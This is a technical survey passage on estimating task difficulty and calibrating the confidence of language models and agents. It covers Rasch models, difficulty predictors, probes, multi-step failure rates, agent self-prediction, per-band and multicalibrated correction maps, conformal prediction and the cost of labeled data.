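The slope a sets how sharply the chance of success falls as difficulty rises past ability. With a = 1, a model of ability 1 has a 73% chance at difficulty 0, 50% at difficulty 1 and 27% at difficulty 2. With a = 3, its chances at difficulties 0 and 2 would be 95% and 5%. Difficulty on this scale can be any number, but for a given model the formula converts it to a failure rate, 1 − P.

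The simplest version, the Rasch model, uses a = 1 for every task. *CWE-bench* (2026) applies it to 250 computer security tasks, which every agent attempted four times. An agent is a language model with software that lets it act, for example by running commands. Three tiers of agents have estimated success rates of 77%, 61% and 42% on a task of median difficulty. For a harder task, on which the top tier's rate is 50%, the formula gives rates of about 32% and 18% for the other two.

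The Rasch model can't estimate a new task's difficulty until attempts at it have been graded, because without them every value fits the data equally well. It also puts tasks in the same order of difficulty for every language model, so it can't represent a task that is unusually hard for only one of them.

### Predicting difficulty from the task text

Researchers can try to predict the missing parameter from the task's description. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) does this for programming tasks, using numerical representations of the text and another model's ratings of features such as how easy a solution is to check. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method's predictions of success had an AUROC of 0.841 on new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and 0.786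 when it used only the problem statement.

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, tested the idea on 17 benchmarks, with 5,230 tasks and 497 agents. They first fitted a Rasch model to the marks. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write its reasoning about each task without attempting it, and used smaller models to measure the token entropy of that text. They used a regression to predict each task's difficulty relative to the rest of its benchmark. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted difficulty and the difficulty from the Rasch model.

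| Features | New tasks from known benchmarks | Benchmarks left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Numerical representation of the reasoning | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Token entropy of the reasoning | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features together | 0.399 | 0.225 |

These correlations are too low to predict a single task's difficulty reliably. On unseen benchmarks, even the best of four regression methods correctly identified the harder of two tasks only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. However, the predictions use far fewer tokens than running the tasks: about 4 million for 100 tasks, compared with 100 million for ten attempts at each task.

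The AUROC of 0.841 may be less impressive than it looks, because Krsteski and Meyer show that this measure can mislead when it pools different agents. In their data, assigning every task the same difficulty still gave an AUROC of 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. Assigning each task its benchmark's average difficulty raised this to 0.806, even though it doesn't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. Their own target instead measures difficulty relative to the benchmark, so it can't show whether an unfamiliar benchmark is easy or hard overall, which a calibrated probability requires.

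Fitted difficulty can also reflect a flawed test. Agents solved one SWE-bench Verified task only 9% of the time, far less often than the regression predicted from the task's description. An OpenAI audit had found that the task's instructions left out necessary information. Agents did better than predicted on another task, which the audit had discussed as an example of contamination, meaning models may have seen the solution in training.

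### Human labels and web search

Human labels did no better when Kordi and colleagues compared them with difficulties estimated from the results of thousands of models. The strongest correlations were 0.56 for answer length on MATH and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps on GSM8K. But the correlation was −0.08 for the number of steps on MATH and −0.28 for answer length on MMLU-Pro, so a rule learned on one test can predict difficulty in the wrong direction on another.

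HotpotQA labels its questions easy, medium or hard. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared these labels with the uncertainty of a small agent, Qwen-1.5B, which had to find its evidence on the web. The agent answered each question 20 times, and they measured its uncertainty by counting the answers that differed in meaning. These counts overlapped heavily across the three labels, so the labels were little help in predicting how much the agent's answers would vary. The study did not compare the labels with the agent's accuracy, so they might still predict its mistakes.

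A search tool changes what makes a question hard. HotpotQA normally comes with paragraphs that contain the evidence, but this agent had to write a search query and rely on the results. The query might target the wrong information, the results might leave out a necessary fact, or two pages might contradict each other. A question that the model can't answer from memory becomes easy if the first result states the answer, and can become hard again if the results change, so an estimate based only on the question and the model doesn't account for the effects of search.

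An agent's search query doesn't show how uncertain the agent was when choosing it. Shi and colleagues give the example of one agent that assigns probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 to three possible queries and another that assigns 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. If both choose the most probable query, the search engine receives the same text from each.

### Hidden states and response length

A probe that reads the hidden state before the model answers can estimate difficulty without sampling. *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (2026) finds the neurons that respond most to difficulty and trains a linear probe on them to estimate the probability that a problem is hard.

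*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) objects that most studies of probes don't control for problem difficulty. A probe that seems to detect a failing attempt may only be detecting a hard problem. This is a serious flaw in a monitor of individual attempts, but not in a difficulty estimator, which is meant to detect hard problems.

Long reasoning makes the estimate harder. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe for GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting had an AUROC of only 0.64. A small neural network trained on the same hidden states reached 0.76, so some of the information was still there in a nonlinear form. But the network was worse than the linear probe at predicting the success rate itself, which is the quantity a difficulty estimate needs.

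Measuring response length requires no extra model calls once the model has answered. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that length predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.965 on one benchmark, while earlier work he cites found 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models. He concludes that length's usefulness depends on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, so a rule fitted to one type may fail on the other. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a study of 9,374 programming runs in which an agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, but this relationship often reversed when different agents were compared on the same task.

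### When agreement hides difficulty

The spread of repeated answers needs no marks, which makes it attractive as a difficulty estimate. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, use the formula

estimated difficulty = H / log K

where K is the number of answers and H is the entropy of the final answers, as in semantic entropy. The estimate is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they all differ. With K = 8, three invented questions give these results.

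| Eight answers | Estimated difficulty | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eight correct | 0 | 0 |
| Five correct, three different mistakes | 0.52 | 0.375 |
| The same mistake eight times | 0 | 1 |

The estimate is circular because it treats the model's consistency as evidence that the question is easy. A correction based on it would leave the model's confidence high, or even raise it, on questions where the model repeats the same mistake, which is where confidence most needs to fall.

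Zhou and colleagues found that their main results stayed the same when they used this estimate instead of difficulty based on graded answers. The estimate can therefore sort questions well enough to show average trends, but it may still be far off on questions where the model repeats a mistake.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls such mistakes self-consistent errors and defines them as errors where 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. Althoubi reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 for detecting these errors in that study, compared with 0.88 for other errors. An AUROC below 0.5 is unsurprising because self-consistent errors have the lowest possible entropy.

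Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more consistent. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks with reasoning mode on and off, which kept each model's parameters the same. With reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question would match rose in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA. This made disagreement between answers a worse way of finding mistakes. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, and the share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right fell by a factor of 2.7.

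Signals based on marked answers can avoid the circularity. Past success, fitted difficulties, and text predictors or probes trained on marks can all show that a model usually fails on a certain kind of question, even when its answers are consistent. Shi and colleagues trained their probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness, so those probes don't avoid the circularity. Yax and colleagues found that even probes trained on correctness can rely on consistency when a task is unfamiliar. Running a program's tests gives evidence that doesn't depend on agreement between answers, but most questions have no such test.

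### Tasks with many steps

If a task has 100 independent steps, each with a 99% chance of success, and any error ruins the result, the chance of completing the task is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. With the same success rate per step, the chance falls below one half at 69 steps. An agent that is perfectly calibrated on each step would still be overconfident by 62 percentage points if it assigned 99% confidence to the whole 100-step task.

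In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that agents have a constant risk of failure for each minute that a person would need for the task. Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. If this were exactly right, length alone would determine an agent's failure rate.

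Errors are rarely so independent. Suppose steps succeed 99.9% of the time on half of the tasks and 98.1% of the time on the other half. The average is still 99%, but the chance of completing 100 steps is 90% on the first kind of task and 15% on the second, or 53% overall. A task's length alone doesn't show which kind it is. At 200 steps the overall chance is 42%, well above the 28% you get by squaring 53%.

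Overall figures can make agents seem less likely to fail as a task goes on, even when the risk at each step is constant. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of success against task length can't distinguish constant risk from declining risk. Ord had by then dropped the assumption of constant risk and concluded that risk declines during a task, but the curves don't establish this.

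Repeated runs help show how much an agent's chance of success varies among tasks of the same length. If an agent has a 50% chance on every task of a given length, two runs at the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, both will succeed 50% of the time. Zhao cites an analysis of data from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. In 83% of cases, an agent's runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

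Being part of a longer task can also make a step harder. Zhao asked two open-weight reasoning models to carry out the same first steps in tasks of two lengths. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer task in all four experiments. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. Multiplying success rates from short tasks can therefore make a long task look easier than it is.

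Recovering from errors raises an agent's chance of completing a long task. If an agent notices and repairs half of its errors, a 99% success rate per step becomes 99.5%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance is 90%. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs. The median error occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the end, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents recover.

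### Agents predicting their own success

An agent can also estimate its chance of success directly. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* on 100 difficult programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One copy of the model read the task and the existing code and estimated the probability of success before work began. Another copy then wrote a solution, and a reviewing copy gave a second estimate.

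| Model | Actual success | Mean estimate after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the solution didn't help the models tell success from failure, although with 100 tasks the differences between the last two columns could be due to chance. Claude's estimates during the work were no better. Its mean estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as much on the tasks Claude solved as on those it failed. Comparing models didn't help either. On 87% of the tasks, all three agreed before the work on whether the attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

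Models predict lower chances of success on harder tasks, but not low enough. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models for their chance of success on two sets of command-line tasks. On the easier set, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder set, the figures were 15 and 41. Each model's overconfidence was similar on both sets, so a single calibration map could remove much of it.

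Experience of failure helps some models decide whether to accept a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming jobs in a row, chosen so that each model could do about half. A success earned a dollar and a failure cost one. After seeing its earlier results, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the jobs, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. Every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

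Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent to state its confidence at every step, with a reward based on whether the whole task succeeded. In a text-based game of household tasks, ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this drop came from learning that success was rare, but the agent also got better at recognizing difficulty. At the first step, AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. When Hathidara compared only attempts at the same task, first-step AUROC was still close to 0.5.

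Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use two programming tasks to show the difference between predicting which tasks an agent will solve and predicting which attempts at a task will succeed. An agent solved one task in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's success rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but 0.5 within each task. Across several collections of repeated runs, monitors that used the early part of an attempt reached a within-task AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55. Stopping attempts early saved enough computation to be worthwhile only when the AUROC was about 0.84 to 0.93. An agent's early prediction can therefore help decide which tasks to attempt, but a correction for individual answers also needs a score that separates good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

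## Making the correction depend on difficulty

A correction can use a difficulty estimate in several ways, from fitting a separate calibration map for each difficulty band to training a network that predicts the right confidence for each question. More flexible methods can follow changes in accuracy more closely, but they usually need more answers marked right or wrong. All of them depend on the quality of the difficulty estimate.

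### One map for each difficulty band

The simplest method sorts the marked answers into difficulty bands and fits a separate map to each. In the invented example where the model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, the map returns 0.95 for the easy band and 0.40 for the hard band. Both values match the accuracy in their band, so the 27.5-point errors of the single map disappear.

Suppose, however, that the system labels only 80% of the questions in each band correctly, and that the fitting set has equal numbers of easy and hard questions. Accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.84 on the questions labeled easy and 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.51 on those labeled hard, and maps fitted to these labels return those values.

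These scores are calibrated within each labeled band but not within each true band. Mean confidence on the easy questions is 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.51 = 0.774, which is 17.6 points too low, and on the hard questions it is 17.6 points too high. If a share q of the labels in each band is correct, the remaining error is 4q(1 − q) times the error of the single map. Labels that are 90% accurate leave 36% of that error, and labels that are 60% accurate leave 96%. A wrong label also increases the error on the mislabeled question. A hard question labeled easy gets a score 44 points too high, compared with 27.5 points under the single map.

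Developers have to fit the maps using the same estimated difficulty labels that the system will use later. Maps fitted using the true difficulty bands would assign a confidence of 0.95 to every question labeled easy, although only 84% of those answers are correct.

Wrong labels do more damage when most questions are hard. The company that shows customers every answer with a score above 0.6 might receive 1,000 questions, 900 of them hard. If 80% of the labels are correct, the system labels 80 easy questions and 180 hard ones as easy, so it shows 260 answers. Of these, 112 (43%) are wrong, although a score of 0.84 implies 16%. With perfect labels, the company would show 100 answers, and five would be wrong.

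*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) reports that calibrating on a benchmark's difficulty labels helps only where the labels are related to whether the model answers correctly. Even then, estimating a failure rate from a handful of similar questions adds noise. On GSM8K, a small model's errors rose steadily with the number of reasoning steps in the solution, but the number of steps alone ranked the errors better than the estimated failure rates did, with a score of 0.649 compared with 0.558.

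### Difficulty as a second input

Instead of fitting separate maps, developers can add the estimated difficulty d to Platt scaling:

g(s, d) = σ(a · logit(s) + b + c · d)

If d is 0 for easy questions and 1 for hard ones, the values a = 1, b = 1.56 and c = −3.35 turn a raw score of 0.8 into 0.95 for an easy question and 0.40 for a hard one. Separate Platt maps for five bands have ten parameters, while this map has three regardless of the number of bands. It also works with a continuous difficulty estimate, so two questions with the same raw score don't get very different corrected scores just because they fall on either side of a band boundary.

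The saving depends on an assumption, which is that difficulty shifts the logit by the same amount at every score. If the score separates right answers from wrong ones on easy tasks but not on hard ones, the slope has to change as well:

g(s, d) = σ((a + e · d) · logit(s) + b + c · d)

Where a + e · d is zero, the map ignores the score and returns the average accuracy at that difficulty.

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) already added inputs to a calibration map, using decision trees to combine the raw confidence with other features, such as the entropy of the model's probabilities over the candidate answers.

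In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) tested a version with many inputs. They had two models with 7 billion parameters write biographies of 8,541 people, then split the texts into single claims and had another model check them. Their map added one term for each of 77 overlapping groups, such as biographies of women. Minimizing log loss sets its derivative with respect to each group's term to zero, which makes mean confidence equal accuracy in each group on the fitting data. Errors at high and low scores can still cancel within a group.

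With Llama 2 7B and a confidence score based on agreement, ordinary Platt scaling had a typical calibration error of about 1.5 points over all claims but 24 points in the worst group. Adding the group terms cut the worst group's error to about 8 points. The groups describe people rather than difficulty, but the result shows that a low overall error can hide a much larger error in one group, and that a few extra terms can greatly reduce it.

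### A temperature for each question

A network can also predict a temperature T(x) from the question, so that the correction becomes σ(logit(s) / T(x)). *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a network to infer one temperature for each task from the model's outputs. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) predicts a temperature for every token from the model's last hidden state, and the training target depends on whether the original model's answer was correct. On short-answer questions, Lamb and colleagues found that a token-level method of this kind did worse than a single fitted temperature.

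Letting the temperature vary with difficulty doesn't remove the floor of 0.5 for scores with two outcomes. In the invented example, a temperature of 0.47 raises the scores on easy questions from 0.8 to 0.95. No temperature can lower the scores on hard questions to 0.40, so they stay at least 0.10 too high.

A network that predicts the confidence directly has no such limit. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) trained the same network to predict either confidence or a temperature. Average ECE on new tasks was 5.4% with confidence and 7.5% with temperature. Their tasks often had more than two options, where the floor is lower, so the floor may not explain the difference. They suggest that predicting confidence is more stable and transfers better.

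### Recalibrating from a few examples

CalibFormer, a network by Dhar and colleagues, adapts to a new task without further training. It relies on in-context learning, in which a prompt contains a few solved examples before the question. The language model predicts each example's label before it reads the correct one, so the examples also serve as a small test of its confidence.

CalibFormer receives five numbers for each position in the prompt. Two are the language model's two highest label probabilities. The other three describe the previous example: whether the prediction was right, the probability the language model gave to the correct label, and the squared error of that probability. CalibFormer uses this sequence to estimate the chance that the final answer is correct. The researchers trained it on three language models and ten tasks, then tested it on other models and tasks. The table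 shows average ECE with randomly chosen examples.

| Model | Uncorrected | Better of two temperatures fitted to the examples | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7% | 9.1% | 7.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 20.9% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2% | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2% | 7.3% | 4.9% |

The Gemini results come from four tasks with five to eight examples each, and the other results come from eight tasks. Giving CalibFormer a numerical representation of each question's content raised its ECE from 5.4% to 8.5%, apparently because it memorized the training tasks. The model's record of right and wrong predictions was more useful on a new task than the task's subject matter.

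That record shows how hard the task is overall but not which questions are hard. Dhar and colleagues report ECE for each task but not separately for its easier and harder questions. The method also works only for tasks with a fixed list of labels.

A model can be recalibrated for a set of questions even without their correct answers. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) fine-tuned a small language model to take 20 unlabeled questions and predict how accurate a larger model would be above each confidence threshold. They trained it on 20,000 artificial mixtures of subjects, such as 80% algebra and 20% virology. In effect, its predictions are based on how the larger model did on the sample's subjects during training.

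On mixtures of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test, this lowered the average ECE of Google's PaLM 2 Large from 0.063 to 0.053 and that of LLaMA 65B from 0.109 to 0.074. A temperature fitted to the same 20 questions with their marks raised the ECE to 0.079 and 0.120. Li and colleagues chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on the 20 questions, a very noisy target, while Dhar and colleagues minimised log loss. Fitting to a small sample is also riskier when there is little to correct. On one task where Qwen3.5-9B started with an ECE of 4.9%, the fitted temperatures raised it to about 7%.

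The method also helped choose thresholds. For a target of 90% accuracy among accepted answers, the predicted threshold for PaLM 2 Large met the target in 85% of the test mixtures, compared with 64% for a threshold from the pooled data and 47% for one from the 20 marked answers. Part of this advantage comes from deliberate caution, because the training penalized overestimates of accuracy five times as heavily as underestimates. With equal penalties, the success rate was 68%.

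The MMLU mixtures combined subjects from the recalibrator's training data. On a language-understanding test with ten kinds of text held out, its success rate was 74%, compared with 63% for the pooled threshold. Without graded answers, the method cannot detect that a model does unusually badly on a subject absent from the training data.

### Multicalibration

Separate maps become awkward when a question belongs to several groups at once, such as "hard", "medical" and "asked in Arabic". Multicalibration, which Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration in all of them. For a group g, let A_g(c) be the accuracy of its answers with score c. The group's squared calibration error is

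E(g) = Σ_c P(C = c | g) · (c − A_g(c))²

Detommaso and colleagues call a score multicalibrated with tolerance α if P(g) · E(g) < α for every group, where P(g) is the group's share of all answers. This definition allows larger errors in smaller groups. With α = 0.01, a group that makes up half of the data can have a typical error of up to 14 points, and one that makes up 5% can have up to 45 points.

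The standard algorithm has four steps.

1. Round every score to the nearest value on a grid with spacing of about α.
2. For each combination of a group and a score level, calculate the share w of all answers that fall into it and their average error Δ, which is accuracy minus the score.
3. If every group is within the tolerance, stop. Otherwise, take the combination with the largest wΔ² and add Δ to the scores of its answers.
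4. Round the new scores to the grid and return to step 2.

In the invented example, the hard answers at 0.8 have w = 0.5 and Δ = −0.40, so wΔ² is 0.08. The easy answers have w = 0.5 and Δ = 0.15, so wΔ² is 0.011. The algorithm moves the hard answers to 0.40 first and then the easy ones to 0.95.

The example can be extended with a group of medical questions that makes up a fifth of the hard band. Accuracy is 0.20 on these questions and 0.45 on the other hard questions, so the band as a whole still has an accuracy of 0.40 and looks calibrated. The medical group at 0.40 has an error of −0.20, so the algorithm moves its hard answers to 0.20. The hard answers that stay at 0.40 are then five points too low, although they looked calibrated before. Correcting one group can create an error in another, so the algorithm has to keep checking.

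The process can't go on forever, because every shift lowers the Brier score. For the answers in the chosen combination, let e = Z − C be the difference between the outcome and the score, with average Δ. Adding Δ to their scores lowers their mean squared error from the average of e² to the average of (e − Δ)², a drop of 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ². The Brier score over all answers therefore falls by wΔ².

If a group exceeds the tolerance, its values of wΔ² add up to more than α. The grid has only about 1/α levels, so wΔ² must be roughly α² or more for at least one level. The number of shifts is limited because the Brier score starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0. Allowing for rounding, which reduces each improvement, Detommaso and colleagues state a limit of 4/α² rounds, or 400 for α = 0.1.

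The proof applies only to the data used for fitting. On new data, a shift estimated from a few answers can make the confidence estimates worse, and the algorithm makes many such shifts.

### Two tests of multicalibration

Detommaso and colleagues brought multicalibration to language models in 2024. They took P(True) scores from four models on six question sets, fitted the corrections to 80% of the data and tested them on the other 20%. They formed groups by clustering questions with similar meanings, and also tried asking a language model to sort the questions into categories.

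They changed the algorithm in three ways to reduce overfitting. The new version corrects all answers above or below a score instead of those at one level, so each correction uses more data. It applies a form of Platt scaling to the chosen answers instead of adding a constant. It stops when the Brier score on separate validation data no longer falls, or when the next correction would affect too few answers. The table gives Brier scores averaged over the four models.

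| Question set | Raw score | Scaling without groups | Standard algorithm | Modified algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.324 | 0.246 | 0.259 | 0.242 |
| MMLU | 0.305 | 0.228 | 0.252 | 0.225 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.261 | 0.236 | 0.252 | 0.236 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.476 | 0.204 | 0.305 | 0.202 |
| MathQA | 0.377 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.173 |
| TriviaQA | 0.280 | 0.201 | 0.208 | 0.197 |

On all six sets, the standard algorithm did worse than a simple correction that uses no groups. The modified algorithm matched or beat the simple correction, but by at most 0.004. Nearly all of the improvement over the raw scores therefore came from ordinary calibration.

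The benefit of the groups is clearer within subjects. On MMLU, the modified algorithm had a lower squared calibration error than scaling without groups in all 16 subject areas. In "Security", the error was 0.024 instead of 0.038, but in most areas the difference was much smaller.

Better groups can make a larger difference. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) added groups based on the model's written reasoning. A second model read each reasoning text and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, seriously considered two answers or corrected an earlier claim.

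These groups revealed errors that cancelled out within a topic. Among Qwen3-8B's answers on computer security with a corrected confidence between 70% and 80%, mean confidence was 76% and accuracy was 75%. But accuracy was 50% when the reasoning had treated several answers as plausible and 91% when it had not, though mean confidence was about the same in both cases.

The next table gives Brier scores on new questions. The third column, added for comparison, is the Brier score from assigning every question the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy.

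| Test | Accuracy | Constant | Raw score | Binning without groups | Topic groups | Topic and reasoning groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83% | 0.139 | 0.233 | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.112 |
| MMLU-Pro | 75% | 0.186 | 0.359 | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA | 62% | 0.236 | 0.294 | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.163 |
| PopQA | 21% | 0.166 | 0.382 | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.109 |

On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, binning without groups hardly improved on the constant, so the raw scores contained little information about individual answers. Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15%, while average calibration within topics stayed about the same. A simpler version, which measured only the length of the reasoning and the frequency of words like "perhaps" and "however", achieved about 60% of this gain on the first three tests but only a fifth on PopQA.

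Reasoning groups reflect the attempt as well as the question, so they could help separate good attempts from bad ones at the same question, which a difficulty band can't do. The experiment used only one answer per question, so it didn't test this.

### Answer sets with a guaranteed rate

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of a probability, and chooses the set to contain the correct answer at a fixed rate, such as 90%. The usual method for a multiple-choice test has three steps, where ε is the permitted rate of misses (0.1 for a 90% target).

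1. For each of n marked questions, calculate one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A high value means that the correct option looked unlikely to the model.
2. Sort these values and use the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. For n = 99 and ε = 0.1, k is 90.
3. For a new question, calculate the same value for every option, and include those at or below the threshold.

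If the threshold is 0.85, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. For a question whose options have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, the set contains the first two.

The guarantee holds only if the new question comes from the same source as the marked ones. The value for its correct option is then equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 places in the sorted order, so it is at or below the threshold at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although the sets will be larger than necessary.

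The 90% is an average over all questions, so, like a pooled calibration error, it can hide differences between easy and hard ones. If half of the questions are easy, with 99% coverage, and half are hard, with 81% coverage, overall coverage is 90%, but 95 of the 100 misses in 1,000 questions are on hard ones. If the mix changes so that nine in ten questions are hard, and coverage at each difficulty stays the same, overall coverage falls to about 83%.

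*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found such differences in two language models. Overall coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings. But for one of the models, Qwen, coverage with a 90% target ranged from 81% to 96% across medical subjects in English and from 78% to 96% in Arabic. The 78% was for surgery, which had 128 questions. If the true rate were 90%, coverage on that many questions would rarely fall below about 85%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall.

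Coverage also differs from confidence in a single answer. When Qwen's set contained only one option, that option was correct 87% of the time in English and 78% in Arabic. But 25% of the English sets and 40% of the Arabic ones contained every option, which guarantees that the correct answer is included but doesn't help the reader.

Setting a separate threshold for each group gives each its own guarantee. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) applies the formula in step 2 to the n marked examples in each group. The formula works only if k is no larger than n, which takes at least nine examples for 90% coverage and 19 for 95%. A group that meets these minimums can still have low coverage, because the guarantee is an average over all the marked samples that could have been drawn. With nine examples, the threshold is the largest of the nine values, and there is a 13% chance that it covers less than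 80% of new questions.

*Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested separate thresholds on forecasts of the scores of 50 AI agents. Each forecast was a range meant to contain the actual score 80% of the time. With one threshold for all agents, the ranges contained the score 80.4% of the time on average, but only 64.6% of the time for the 15 agents whose scores varied most. A separate threshold for those 15 widened their ranges and raised the figure to 80.4%.

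Results on text are more mixed. In Liu and Wu's experiments on biographies, ordinary conformal methods met their targets overall but missed them by up to ten points on average across groups. Taking the groups into account reduced these errors, but by less than in Liu and Wu's calibration experiments. In *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026), using a separate threshold for each possible label reduced the shortfall on hard or rare labels but did not remove it.

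A 90% guarantee for every individual question would be better still, but *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) explains that this is impossible with a finite sample without strong assumptions. A new question will usually not be among the marked ones, and unless we assume that similar questions behave alike, the marks on other questions place no limit on how the model does on the new one. A set that met the guarantee would have to be too large to be useful.

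A workable compromise is to choose some features of the questions and require

average of f(x) · (covered − 0.9) = 0

for every function f built from them, where "covered" is 1 if the set contains the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. With f = 1 for all questions, this is ordinary coverage. With f = 1 for hard questions and 0 for the rest, it is coverage within the hard band. With an estimated difficulty as the feature, the threshold can change smoothly as questions get harder.

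Coverage on open-ended questions is also limited because the set can contain only answers that the model has produced. According to *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026), if the sampled answers include a correct one for only 40% of the questions in a group, coverage for that group can't exceed 40% at any threshold, so a 90% target is unreachable.

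### The cost of marked answers

Every additional band or group needs its own marked answers. To estimate an accuracy p to within h, with 95% confidence, takes about

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / h²

answers. The number is highest at p = 0.5, where an error of at most five points requires 385 marked answers. Five difficulty bands with ten score levels each make 50 cells, and 50 × 385 is about 19,000. If each answer needed a new expert question at the $300 or so that GPQA's questions cost, the total would be almost $6 million.

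Cells with very high or low accuracy need fewer marked answers. At p = 0.95, 73 are enough. Unless someone deliberately collects examples for each cell, the rarest cell determines the total. If a cell receives one answer in 200, filling it with 385 requires marking 77,000 answers. Marking 20 attempts at the same question doesn't help much, because they mostly show how the model does on that one question.

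With many cells, some are also likely to fail by chance. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out that separate guarantees for each group don't guarantee that all groups will meet their targets at once. If each group has an independent 5% chance of missing its target, the chance that at least one does is 23% for five groups and 92% for 50. Stricter limits for each group solve this, but they require still more data or reduce the number of answers accepted.

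### Pooling across bands

Bands can share data, because accuracy in one band is usually some guide to accuracy in the next. One method starts from a map fitted to all the data and moves each band only part of the way towards its own accuracy. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) does this for difficulty estimates in ten clusters of training examples, using 3,000 labeled examples in all. The weight on a cluster's own data is

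λ = n / (n + τ)

where n is the number of labeled examples in the cluster and τ is a constant. The same formula can correct confidence. Suppose τ is 25 and accuracy in a band is 30 points below what the overall map returns. With 25 marked answers, the correction is 15 points, and with 225 it is 27. A band without any marked answers keeps the overall map.

The best τ is roughly the variance of a single outcome divided by the variance of the true differences between bands. An outcome with a probability near one half has a variance of about 0.25. If bands typically differ from the overall map by 10 percentage points, the variance between bands is 0.01 and τ is 25. If they differ by 25 points, τ is 4, and the correction for even a small band should depend mostly on that band's own data.

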